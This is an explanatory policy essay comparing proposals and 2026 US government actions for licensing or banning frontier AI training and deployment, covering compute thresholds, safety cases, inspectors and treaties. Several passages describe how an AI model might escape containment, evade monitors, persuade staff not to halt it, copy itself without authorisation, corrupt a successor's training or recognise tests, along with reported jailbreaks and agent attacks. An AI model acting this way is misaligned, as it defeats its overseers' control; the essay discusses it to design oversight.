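A developer would need a training licence for any run above 10²⁵ FLOP. To get one, it would have to explain how it would reduce risks and shut down a system that became too dangerous. Any cloud provider or data centre with more than 10¹⁷ FLOP per second of computing capacity, or about 100 H100s, would need a compute licence, and would have to track its hardware and check who its customers were. A company that built a product on a licensed model would need an application licence, which the regulator would grant automatically unless the company had made the model significantly more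 capable.

Like *A Narrow Path*, the brief would forbid AI that can escape its environment or improve other AI systems, at any level of compute. It would also ban systems that surpass human intelligence in general tasks and systems without a safety case. A developer that broke these rules could lose its licence and its systems and face criminal charges. The plan would ban superintelligence but license work below that level, with no limit on the number of licences.

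Cost would not keep the number of companies very low either. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP now costs about $10 million, and about a dozen developers have already completed one. The ban on AI that improves AI might restrict the leading companies more than the licence would. Their engineers use language models to write software, some of which trains the next model, and the brief does not explain how much of this would be illegal. An AI Safety Board would define the forbidden capabilities, so companies would depend heavily on how it interprets the ban.

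### Plan A: a slowdown that keeps the companies in business

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario, sets out Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. According to Astral Codex Ten, existing companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek would keep training and selling models. The two governments would cap the capabilities of those models and raise the cap together, at the same rate. In the mid-2030s they would pause at roughly the level of the best human experts and use the AI to work on alignment.

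The governments would control the companies through their chips. Chip makers would ship only to licensed customers, and owners of existing chips would move them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. By the proposal's estimate, inspectors would find about 98.5% of existing chips.

The *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, a supplement to the scenario, divides these sites into two types. Companies could train models and run experiments only in R&D data centres. They would serve customers from inference data centres, which could run only approved models. They would still own and operate their R&D data centres, but several companies would share each campus, and American and Chinese auditors would make sure every company logged its activity.

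| What a company wants to do | Would Plan A allow it? | Who would oversee it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train a model or run experiments | Yes, in an R&D data centre and below the ceiling | Its own government and auditors from both powers, with most of the research open to the public |
| Use AI to do AI research | Yes, but only inside an R&D data centre | The same, with extra controls on the AI |
| Sell access to a model | Yes, if the model is on the approved list | Its own government, with logs of use in dangerous fields such as pandemic research |
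| Train above the ceiling | Only after both governments raise it | Washington and Beijing |

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* that each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked what they were doing. There would be no world regulator. He thinks a monopoly or oligopoly on AI would be "terrible", and he wants other companies and countries to catch up with the leaders.

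Plan A therefore licenses places and chips instead of choosing a few developers. Anyone could buy computing time in an R&D data centre and get the same access to frontier research as a company's own staff. Companies would also have less reason to race because they would have to publish their training methods almost immediately. If a company found a more powerful design that was harder to monitor, its competitors would soon have it too.

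The authors guess that with this openness, about 67% of new algorithmic ideas would leak to secret projects. They put the figure at about 47% if auditors redacted what left the sites, and about 14% if researchers had to stay inside. They call these estimates very rough and admit that they are not security experts. They accept the leaks because they worry more about badly informed regulators than about secret projects.

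The companies would keep the weights secret. Under the supplement, data could leave an R&D site for the public record at only about one megabyte per second. At that rate, a thief who could use the whole allowance would need 10¹² ÷ 10⁶ = 10⁶ seconds, or less than twelve days, to copy one terabyte, the size of the largest open models. Astral Codex Ten's claim that bandwidth limits would make stealing a model over the network take decades does not follow from this figure. The public database would probably protect the weights better, because everything sent out would also appear there and other people could notice it.

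### Who would settle disputes under Plan A?

A critic, in an essay also titled *AI 2040*, objects that the plan describes in detail how each power could destroy the other's data centres but not how the two would decide what to allow. In one episode of the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress on AI that keeps learning after its release. American regulators want a ban but Chinese regulators do not, and the two presidents argue by telephone until China agrees to a ban in both countries. The critic doubts that either country would sign such an intrusive agreement without knowing how it would settle disputes.

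One of the plan's authors replied that they had debated how much structure to impose, and that even muddling through case by case would be better than the current situation. That may be true for governments, but case-by-case decisions would be a poor basis for a company's licence, because a company could spend billions on a permitted method and lose the right to use it after one telephone call. MacAskill's project at least has a procedure, although its vote counting is ambiguous.

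A reader who commented on the AI Futures Project's announcement objected that if leaders really believed superintelligence was so dangerous, they would be unlikely to leave it in private hands, and American politicians might take the companies over. Plan A puts the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, and Kokotajlo cites a roughly 15% chance of total catastrophe even if it does.

### What keeps the number of licence holders small

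None of these plans sets a legal quota, so the number of licence holders would depend mostly on cost. Belfield expects rules for frontier developers to cover only five to ten companies, because so few can afford frontier training.

Security requirements can reduce the number further. Suppose AI companies together earn *R* a year and each must spend *C* to compete. At most *R* ÷ *C* companies of equal size can cover their costs. If a licence adds a security cost *S*, the number falls to *R* ÷ (*C* + *S*). With hypothetical revenue of $100 billion and costs of $10 billion per company, ten companies could survive. Another $10 billion each for guards, secure buildings and inspections would cut that to five. A regulator could therefore halve the number of companies without choosing which ones remain. Plan A would soften this effect, because a small developer could rent space in a data centre someone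 else had secured.

A quota keeps out even a newcomer with enough money and a better safety record than the licensed companies. An oligopoly that depends on cost tends to break up as more companies can afford to cross a fixed compute threshold, but a quota would last until the law changed. The companies it protected would have good reason to lobby against a change.

A quota also lets officials know in advance how many companies they must inspect, so they can set a number their staff can handle. If they rely on cost to limit the number, they might have five companies to inspect one year and twenty a few years later. But they would not have to choose which companies get licences, which is the part of a reserved licence most open to favouritism.

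In practice the two can be hard to tell apart, because established companies can ask for rules that they can afford to follow and newcomers can't. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), has warned against letting companies use safety concerns to obtain rules that protect them from competition, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

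### What American law already allowed

A government could also try to license AI companies under existing laws. The Institute for Law & AI examined this for the United States in a memorandum written while President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI was still in force. It divided a full licensing system into separate permissions to obtain the hardware for frontier models, create the models, and distribute them. It concluded that existing laws could not support the full system, but that several could support parts of it.

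| Existing power | How it could work as a licence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Officials could reserve scarce chips for companies that met safety conditions, or order other companies to put different work first | No government has used the power to allocate goods since the Cold War |
| Export controls | Companies would need a licence to give foreigners chips, models or technical help | Published software is mostly exempt, and free-speech law may limit the rest |
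| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | Companies could sell AI abroad only after a safety evaluation | It covers only dealings with a foreign element, and "informational materials" are exempt |
| Conditions on federal contracts | Contractors would have to train and release models under agreed rules | A company can turn down federal money |
| Consumer protection law | The FTC could require safety practices and audits when it settled a case | It would proceed one company at a time |

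The Defense Production Act, a Korean War law, comes closest to a licence for training itself. The institute thought the government was unlikely to use it so aggressively, because even during the COVID-19 pandemic officials used it to increase production, not to restrict it. The act also lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies and shields those companies from antitrust suits. Companies could use such an agreement to set a common pace for larger training runs, which the institute calls a kind of voluntary pseudo-licensing. The act was due to expire in September 2025 unless Congress renewed it.

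Export controls are faster. The Commerce Department can require a company to get a licence for a particular action by sending it an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once, without the usual public comment period. The department used one in August 2022 to stop Nvidia from selling certain chips to China and Russia without a licence. Four years later it used the same kind of letter against Anthropic.

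### From Mythos to GPT-5.6

In April 2026 Anthropic, on its own initiative, withheld its Mythos model from wide release because it was unusually good at hacking. In the online magazine Persuasion, Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as confirming that Mythos broke into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. Miotti campaigns for a ban and does not describe the test, so it is hard to judge how realistic the test was.

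On 2 June President Trump signed an executive order in response. The order asks companies to show the government powerful new models before releasing them, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). It also includes a disclaimer, quoted by the Center for American Progress, that it does not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models.

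By then Anthropic had prepared Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, which it released to the public. On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered it to keep foreign nationals from using either model, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone. An essay on the Harvard Law Review's blog identifies the order as an "is informed" letter under Part 744 of the export rules. According to HEAL Security's *U.S. Commerce Dept Imposes Export Controls on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed it and cited a 2018 law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies. Tech Policy Press' *Did the US Government Just Set an AI Export Precedent* mentions reports that a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards, had prompted the order.

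About two weeks later, Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply the technology to named organisations and their foreign staff without a licence. He also exempted Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Tech Policy Press' *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain*. Anthropic later announced that the government had lifted the controls on both models, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5*.

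OpenAI was the next company to seek the government's approval. On 26 June it released GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. OpenAI had planned a general release, but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the launch was limited "at the request of the US government". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the model for a broad launch. The review had delayed that launch by twelve days.

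### A framework that nobody outside can read

The June order told officials to write a framework for these reviews. In late July it was still unclear how the reviews would work, which models would count as frontier models and whether companies could really refuse (Hess, 2026, *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models*). On 3 August the White House announced that it had finished the framework, but it did not publish the document, the tests or a starting date (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). It had still not published the framework on 10 September (CBS News, 2026, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*).

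The framework applies to "covered frontier models". Conner equates these with models at or beyond the current frontier, but the official definition may be different. If he is right, the rule has no compute threshold, and a model that needs review this year may not need it next year. To tell whether its unfinished model was covered, a developer would have to compare it with whatever competitors had just released, whereas under ControlAI's plan it could calculate this in advance.

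Since August the government has moved towards self-regulation without withdrawing the framework. On 29 September six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on internal controls and outside audits. National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord* points out that it creates no legal duty, penalty or supervising agency. On 4 October Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" to coordinate federal policy, with a report due in 120 days (early February 2027), according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). Baker Botts reports that the force first met at the end of October to discuss how existing laws could apply to AI companies, and that the FTC is investigating several of them.

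### Licensing without a statute?

Conner argues that these steps together amount to licensing, although none of them does so alone. The administration decides what standards a new model must meet, who may use it early and when the company may release it, though Congress never passed a law giving it that power. In his view, the order against Anthropic was a warning to every other developer, which is why OpenAI agreed to a limited launch two weeks later. He adds that the administration was already in a legal fight with Anthropic, which the Defense Department had been trying to designate a "supply chain risk" since February. A company might therefore reasonably doubt that officials would judge its model on safety alone.

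The government says companies take part voluntarily. Its order rules out a mandatory licence, and Trump has described his approach as "tremendous self-policing". Sanger (2026), in *Trump's AI safety pact revives Biden-era model*, worries about how little regulation there is, but he gives the government's view some indirect support by observing that OpenAI and Anthropic need more government approvals to build a data centre than to release a model.

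Both accounts are partly right. The letter to Anthropic imposed a licence requirement for foreign access, whatever the June order promised. OpenAI delayed GPT-5.6 after a request, which it might have been able to refuse. The Anthropic case does not settle the important question of what would happen to a company that refused, because the reported reason for the letter was a weakness in the model's safeguards, not a refusal to submit to review. Conner's claim about an implicit threat is plausible, but it depends on one order and one company's response to it.

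If this is a licensing system, it is an unusually bad one for applicants, because it lacks the published conditions and the way to appeal that a licensing law normally has. OpenAI got its answer in twelve days, but other companies can't know whether to expect the same. The Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, which welcomes the September accord, makes a similar complaint from the opposite political direction, finding that companies still do not know when the government may intervene, on what grounds, or with which tools. Conner thinks a president may sometimes need a temporary power to restrict a model, and he mentions two bills, the Frontier Act and the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts to write the rules.

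### Control over release, not training

The American measures covered only finished models, so any company could continue with its next training run. But the order against Anthropic applied to the company's own foreign employees as well as its foreign customers, and Lutnick later had to exempt the employees. For two weeks Anthropic could not legally let some of its staff use its best models, which may have slowed its research. A longer order could do more damage to a developer's next model than a limit on releases would suggest.

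Export law is also a poor foundation for a lasting licence. The Harvard Law Review's essay treats it as unsettled whether a company exports anything when its model answers a foreign user's question. If a court decided that it does not, the Commerce Department would lose much of its control over models that companies run on their own servers. A company that could reliably check nationality could keep serving Americans under the same order that shut Anthropic down. Export controls are weakest against a developer that publishes its weights, because published software is mostly exempt.

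The measures were also national, so they could not stop a Chinese company from releasing a model as capable as Mythos. Kokotajlo nevertheless now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies before it invites China to match the rules. As an early step, he suggests making companies use 80% of their compute to serve customers and only 20% for research. He argues that Chinese developers mostly build on American advances, so slowing American research would slow theirs. The critic of Plan A puts the American lead at perhaps eight months and is unsure whether it will grow or shrink. If it shrinks, American restraint will slow China less, and American companies will have a stronger argument against accepting limits alone.

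## What a licence holder would have to do: safety, security and inspection

The American approvals of 2026 applied to finished models, but a strict licence for the top tier would apply from before training starts until the company stops using the model. Aguirre's rules for RT-3, his tier for AGI, would require an approved safety and security plan before training and a safety case before deployment.

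*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) gives the most detailed account of the stages in between. It takes no position on whether the US government should run a single AGI project, but sets out seven safeguards that such a project would need: reporting channels, rules for pausing, a board with legal authority, internal audit and risk monitoring, a geopolitics division, a programme to develop treaty verification methods, and limits on AI that does AI research. Most of these would suit a licensed company too, though tracking foreign rivals is a job for a government.

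Suppose a company wants to train an RT-3 model with 5×10²⁶ FLOP, ten times as much as it used for its last model. The run would stay below Aguirre's cap of 10²⁷ FLOP, and a scheme that licensed work above its cap would presumably have requirements at least as strict. The table combines the two authors' conditions and fills the gaps with conditions from OpenAI's guidelines and other American proposals.

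| Stage | Condition | Evidence | Who judges | If the company fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Application | A complete safety and security plan | Planned FLOP, site, expected abilities, safeguards, rules for stopping | The national authority's staff | It revises the plan |
| Approval | Risk during training stays below a set limit | Safety case and a critic's reply to it | The national authority | It cannot start training |
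| Monitored training | The company follows its plan | Computing records, logs, alerts | Resident inspectors | The run pauses |
| Tests at each step | Dangerous abilities stay below agreed levels | Capability tests, attacks on the safeguards | The company's testers and outside evaluators | It reports the result, and pauses if the model passes a higher limit |
| Continue or stop | The next stage is safe too | An updated safety case | An expert board, by more than a simple majority | The model stays at its present stage |
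| Deployment | The RT-3 requirements for use | A safety case for that use, audits, a working shutdown mechanism | The national authority | The company cannot release the model |
| Renewal or withdrawal | The safety case still holds | Incident reports, new tests | The national authority, with an appeal | The authority restricts or withdraws permission |

### Applying for permission to train

Aguirre does not list what the plan must contain, but OpenAI's guidelines give a fair idea. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, says developers should have to produce structured safety documents before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results. Ideally the documents would amount to a safety case, but OpenAI calls that an aspiration and expects it to be difficult to make one as rigorous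 as those in aviation or nuclear power.

The documents would explain how the company trains the model to behave as intended, contains it, and monitors what it does, according to Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a summary on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn. Another employee then writes a "dissent report", looking for flaws in the argument and separately estimating the risk, and the training team has to reply. The reviewers include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

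This arrangement's weakness is that all the reviewers work for the company. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026), two employees warned executives about poor security months before OpenAI's agents attacked outside organisations in 2026, and the executives told them testing had to go ahead quickly so the models could come out on time. A licensing authority would put the final decision outside the company. It could still require the dissent report, which would show officials where the company's engineers thought the argument was weakest.

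Aguirre would also use liability law. Keep the Future Human treats building or running highly general, capable and autonomous AI as an "abnormally dangerous" activity. A developer would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful, and a victim could claim the full amount from any responsible party. Executives could be personally liable for gross negligence. A developer could return to ordinary liability, which depends on fault, if an agency or an accredited auditor approved a safety case showing that the expected harm was negligible. Because a safety case would both earn a company permission and reduce its legal risk, the company would have two reasons to make it sound as reassuring as possible.

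### How a safety case works

Industries such as nuclear power used safety cases long before AI developers did. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) applies them to the decision to deploy a system. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) also covers the decision to develop one, which is the use needed for a training licence.

An argument that something is safe enough needs a limit on acceptable risk. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission wants reactor designers to show that a large core meltdown would happen less than once in 10,000 years. She proposes that the project's board set similar limits for AI, perhaps with a lower tolerance for an irreversible loss of control than for other harms.

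For the company's run, suppose the limit is a 1 in 10,000 chance that the model gets out of its training environment without anybody noticing. The numbers here are invented, but a short safety case might look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|
| The model would seriously try to get out in at most 1 run in 100 | The behaviour of smaller models trained in the same way | A larger model may behave differently |
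| If it tried, containment would fail at most 1 time in 20 | Testers attack the containment 60 times and never get through | The model may be a better attacker than the testers |
| If containment failed, monitors would miss the escape at most 1 time in 10 | Staff stage 30 escapes and the monitors catch them all | Staged escapes may be easier to spot |

The company multiplies these figures and gets 1/100 × 1/20 × 1/10 = 1/20,000, half the permitted risk. The numbers of tests come from a statistical rule that if *n* independent trials produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Sixty trials without a failure therefore support a rate of 1 in 20. Testing the whole claim directly would take 60,000 such trials, so engineers divide it into parts.

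Staged attacks can support the company's figures for containment and monitoring, as long as they resemble real attacks. The same kind of testing would take 300 frontier training runs to support the estimate of how often the model would try to escape, so the company has to infer that estimate from smaller models. An inspector may reasonably find the inference too optimistic.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. A model capable enough to break containment may also be able to evade the monitors. If it always could, the risk would be 1/100 × 1/20 = 1/2,000, five times the limit. The company and the inspector could therefore agree on every test result but disagree about whether the run was legal.

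### Protecting the weights from thieves

The plan also has to cover theft. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a report by RAND, an American research institute, which found that stopping a determined state from stealing a model's weights may be impossible without government help. RAND's 2024 report rates protection by the strongest attacker it is likely to stop:

- Level 1 stops amateurs.
- Level 2 stops professional hackers looking for easy targets.
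- Level 3 stops criminal gangs and dishonest employees.
- Level 4 stops the ordinary operations of the most capable states.
- Level 5 stops the operations those states treat as their highest priority.

Aguirre requires cybersecurity for RT-3 but does not say which attackers it must withstand. Brundage demands that a joint project be able to resist the most capable thieves, which amounts to level 5, and the isolated, guarded site in Hausenloy and colleagues' plan seems to aim at the same standard. A lower level would make little sense for a reserved licence, because if only a few developers had the most capable models, foreign intelligence services would have few other places to steal them from. But a government could protect two or three sites much more easily than twenty.

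Preventing a model from escaping is a separate problem from preventing its theft, although some measures help with both. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company now trains frontier models on a cluster cut off from the internet. It also restricts what a model can do on the computer it uses and isolates that work from the underlying machine. Teams of its strongest models then test these barriers by trying to break out. Cutting the internet connection also makes remote theft harder, but it does not stop an employee from copying the weights onto a drive and walking out.

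An inspector can confirm that a cluster has no outside connection and that guards search people as they leave. Confirming that it meets security level 5 is much harder, because only a top-priority attack by a major state would really test it. The authority would probably have to ask its own government's hackers to attempt a theft and, if they failed, decide how much that proved.

### Training in steps

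Once training begins, Hastings-Woodhouse would have technical teams report at regular intervals, such as every quarter, and whenever a model shows one of a list of dangerous abilities. They would also report each time "effective compute", meaning training compute adjusted for better algorithms, grows by a set factor. She notes that OpenAI's safety rules called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold.

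If effective compute grows by a factor *G* and the company tests at every factor *m*, the number of tests is log *G* ÷ log *m*, rounded down. The company's tenfold increase would require three tests if it tested at every doubling, but only one under either of the looser rules. More tests slow the work, but they make it less likely that a dangerous ability develops unnoticed. In August 2026 OpenAI voluntarily held back its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it used smaller runs to study the model's behaviour and check its safeguards.

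A team should have to report an ability at a level well below the one at which it has to stop, so that the board has time to react. In an emergency, Hastings-Woodhouse would let any member of the technical staff halt a run by telling a designated colleague, who would carry out the order. That colleague would have no contact with the model, in case it had become persuasive enough to talk people out of stopping it. Within an hour, the person who asked for the halt might have to justify it to the audit and risk teams. If they found the threat credible, the matter would go to the board and a senior official within a few more hours. Longer pauses would need more senior approval.

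Somebody could abuse this power to sabotage the project. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder version in which staff could only request a pause, but regards the power to stop at once as more cautious because a dangerous situation could develop within hours. Under OpenAI's guidelines, Bu reports, a training job also pauses automatically if nobody responds to a high-priority alert in time. Inspectors could test that rule by triggering a false alert, and it would work even if junior staff were afraid to speak up.

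### Who decides whether to continue

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests four checkpoints at which the company would have to present a safety case:

- before pre-training, the long phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of data
- after pre-training, before the further training that adapts the model for use
- before employees use the model for research or other work
- before the model gets access to more systems, data or computing power

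At each checkpoint, a supermajority of the board would have to approve the model before it could proceed. The board's members would be civilians with technical expertise in catastrophic AI risks, and Congress would give the board binding authority. If the company could not make its case, even if only because the science was inadequate, the model would not proceed. A separate team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. It would have no part in managing the risk, because people tend to overrate safety methods they have chosen.

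Aguirre's table has no checkpoint between training and deployment, so a developer could use a trained model internally without a further check unless internal use counts as deployment. It does count under the definition in *Safety cases for frontier AI*, which includes applying a system to certain real-world tasks, and an authority should probably adopt a similar definition. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that some of the worst dangers arise during internal use, for example if a model sets up an unauthorised copy of itself inside the company or corrupts the training of its successor.

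OpenAI has since proposed checkpoints that would apply to the whole industry. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate at each of a series of capability thresholds, starting with how well people can monitor a model, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), a summary written with AI assistance. To help decide when a model has reached a threshold, OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. If the model gives probability *pᵢ* to the word that actually comes next at position *i* in a text of *N* words, then

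perplexity = exp( −(1/*N*) Σ ln *pᵢ* )

A model that gave every correct word a probability of 1/8 would have a perplexity of 8, and a model that predicted the text better would score lower. Models predict pieces of words, and developers divide words up differently, so a regulator would need a common unit as well as a text that no model had trained on. Two inspectors should then get the same number. Perplexity could therefore show that a check was due, but not whether the model should pass it. OpenAI has not specified the threshold or how a model would pass the check.

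### Inspectors, evaluators and logs

The authority would need a way to check what the company tells it. The American policy paper *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would put federal examiners inside the leading developers, with full access to their models and facilities, to review safeguards during development. It compares the examiners with the officials who oversee large banks and nuclear plants, and with Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. The examiners would use a published hazard scale covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control, with safeguards for each level. Their job would not cover business decisions. That limit might be awkward in practice, because when a company cuts a test short, it is often to meet a release date, which is a business decision.

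Anthropic has begun a voluntary form of inspection. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a team from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, was getting access similar to an employee's. Six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. Anthropic cannot block what they publish, but it can ask them to remove narrow categories of information, such as customer data and details of model architecture. METR can then state publicly whether it thinks the removal was justified. Anthropic has two lower levels of access, and evaluators at the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, need its permission to publish.

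OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, approves of the assessors chosen but says the terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised in September. A company that sets its own terms can give less access than it promised, but a licence could specify the level of access for every holder.

The number of inspectors matters as much as their access. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs doubts that six people can audit a frontier laboratory. Large banks have whole teams of resident examiners and decades of established procedure, and he expects the METR researchers to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. He wants the number of evaluators to grow as models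 become more capable. A licence could require that, and an authority would be more likely to find enough qualified people if there were only a few holders.

Evaluators also need to be independent of the company they assess. Anthropic believes they should not own shares in it, but Anthropic directly pays one of its own evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture, and runs a joint business group with it. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that a group of evaluators objected to such ties in an open letter. An authority could avoid the problem by charging licence holders a fee and choosing the evaluators itself.

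Inspectors cannot watch everything as it happens, so they need good records. Under OpenAI's guidelines, the company would keep tamper-proof records of what its AI agents do in training, tests and internal use, and would give auditors enough access to check the safety case against them. The records would help after an incident, provided the company had recorded the right things.

### Permission to deploy, and how to lose it

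Before the company could release its RT-3 model, Aguirre would require a safety case showing that the risk of major harm was below an authorised level. The model would also have to meet specifications for cybersecurity, controllability, alignment with human values and resistance to malicious use, and have a shutdown mechanism that nobody could remove. For RT-2 models, he also requires independent audits and approval from the authorities of every country where people could use the model. His entry for RT-3 does not repeat these requirements, but presumably they apply there too, since RT-3 is the more dangerous tier.

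A company can easily provide the shutdown mechanism while the model runs only on its own servers, because it can switch the model off for everyone, as Anthropic did in June. Making the mechanism impossible to remove is harder, because it would have to work even if someone stole the model or the company did not want to use the mechanism. If the company published the weights, anybody could run a copy without the mechanism unless the chips were designed to work only with permission. In practice, RT-3 would therefore rule out open-weight release.

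*Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the Washington think tank Third Way, would give trusted defenders of critical infrastructure access to a model first. The company could then use evidence from this limited release to apply for approval of a wider one. Decisions to release or block a model would be temporary and reversible where possible.

Neither Aguirre nor Hastings-Woodhouse sets an expiry date for permission. An authority could require a new safety case every year, but a serious problem might arise sooner. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes that developers send the government confidential quarterly reports on how far AI has automated their research, and report any material change within four business days. OpenAI's guidelines call for the company to prepare to pause every affected run if it discovers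 something that might invalidate the safety case, such as a new security flaw.

The order against Anthropic shows how badly withdrawal can go without such rules. Rasser (2026) recounts in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* that Fable 5 was offline for 18 days after Amazon researchers reportedly got past its safeguards, and that Anthropic said the government's letter gave no specific details of its concern. He wants Congress to create a security review agency with emergency powers and proportionate remedies. Safety cases would make such remedies easier to choose. If a jailbreak disproved only the company's claim that the model resists misuse by hackers, the authority could restrict the model's cyber abilities and leave the rest of the service running.

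### What inspectors can measure

In *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Just Security, 2026), Martin and Kelly argue that governments can constrain how companies develop and deploy frontier AI in ways that can be verified, reported and independently audited. This seems right for many licence conditions. An inspector can count FLOP, look for an internet connection, time the response to an alert, compare logs with the approved plan, and check that the board voted before the company proceeded.

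No measurement can show that a model's values match people's, or that a model that behaves well in tests will also behave well in use. Apollo Research warns that models may recognise when they are being tested. How much risk to permit is a political choice, and experts' estimates of the actual risk vary enormously. Capability tests are partly objective, because people can agree on a score but disagree about how much danger it represents. If the authority avoided these arguments by enforcing only what it could measure, a company could meet every condition and still train a dangerous model.

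Licensing law would therefore need a way to settle technical disputes. Hastings-Woodhouse describes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's process for its own staff, in which three people with relevant expertise, ideally from outside the objector's chain of command, review the disagreement. The objector can appeal. She would also let the objector use a representative to stay anonymous. An authority could use similar panels when an inspector and a company disagreed about a safety case, but it would have to decide whether training could continue during the review. Under Hastings-Woodhouse's rule that the developer has to prove safety, training would pause. A company with thousands of idle chips would then press for a quick decision, and the panel would have to resist that pressure.

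## What a licence permits that a ban does not

Under a complete ban, no authority could approve a company's safety case for training a top-tier model. However, proposed bans usually allow exceptions or describe how the ban might end, and some come quite close to a licence for one laboratory.

The table compares MAGIC, the single laboratory that Hausenloy and colleagues propose, with three texts that would ban work at the top tier. Aguirre classifies RT-4, the tier above his compute caps, as "prohibited pending" an international agreement to lift the caps. MIRI's draft agreement of November 2025, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ FLOP, as would the draft treaty in Miotti's *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023).

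| Question | Hausenloy and colleagues | Aguirre (RT-4) | Scher and colleagues | Miotti |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What top-tier work continues? | Research on the largest existing models, then slow expansion | None | None, apart from projects that officials judge safe | Possibly research by an international agency |
| Who does it? | MAGIC | Nobody | Any developer with an exception | The agency, if anyone |
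| What evidence unlocks more? | Proof that models at the existing level are safe | Something like provable guarantees of safety | Nothing stated in the treaty text | "Compelling evidence" that the agency can build human-level AI and superintelligence safely |
| Who decides? | Not stated | Governments, by international agreement | The United States and China, by consensus | The agency |
| What if nobody decides? | MAGIC stops expanding | The caps stay | The ban stays | The ban stays |
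| What happens to existing models? | MAGIC studies them, and others can apparently go on using theirs | They stay in use | They stay in use, with a limit on further training | Owning or using one above 10²⁴ FLOP becomes illegal |

The proposals differ most on what work could continue. As soon as a MAGIC treaty took effect, its laboratory could start experimenting with new models as capable as the best existing ones. Under MIRI's and Miotti's texts, nobody could start an ordinary training run as large as GPT-4's, but Aguirre's caps would allow one.

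If nobody made a decision, a licence would hold capability where it was, much as a ban would, because MAGIC would have to stop building when it could not prove its models safe. But MAGIC would still have its staff, chips and recent experience of training at that scale, so it could start again within weeks of a favourable decision. After a ten-year ban, developers would first have to rebuild their teams.

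Miotti's treaty is the strictest on existing models and the least clear on exceptions. It would require states to ban possessing and using models above its threshold as well as developing them, so OpenAI would have had to withdraw GPT-4, which it had released earlier the same year. Today the rule would also apply to anyone with a downloaded copy of DeepSeek-R1. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using published models.

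The treaty never mentions MAGIC, although *Taking control*, the policy paper Miotti published in the same period, exempts MAGIC from the same compute line. The treaty provides for an international agency that would research "highly powerful" systems. States would have to prohibit "civilian or military" work above the line, and it is debatable whether the agency's research would count as either. The agency could also lift the compute line, but it has no stated power over a separate clause that bans human-level AI and superintelligence at any level of compute. Probably because of a drafting slip, the treaty's literal wording would require an amendment before the agency could build human-level AI, even if the agency had proved that it knew how to do so safely.

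### How MIRI's agreement would work

Scher and colleagues want the United States and China to lead a coalition that nearly every other country would eventually join. They chose these two because either could ruin the agreement by staying out. They estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months.

The two countries would be the first members of an Executive Council that decides by consensus, so each would have a veto. A Coalition Technical Body would run the system day to day under a director-general, whom the council would appoint for four years, renewable once. Other countries would accept the same limits but have no vote unless the council admitted them as members. The drafters defend the small council as faster and more flexible, but that might not persuade France or India.

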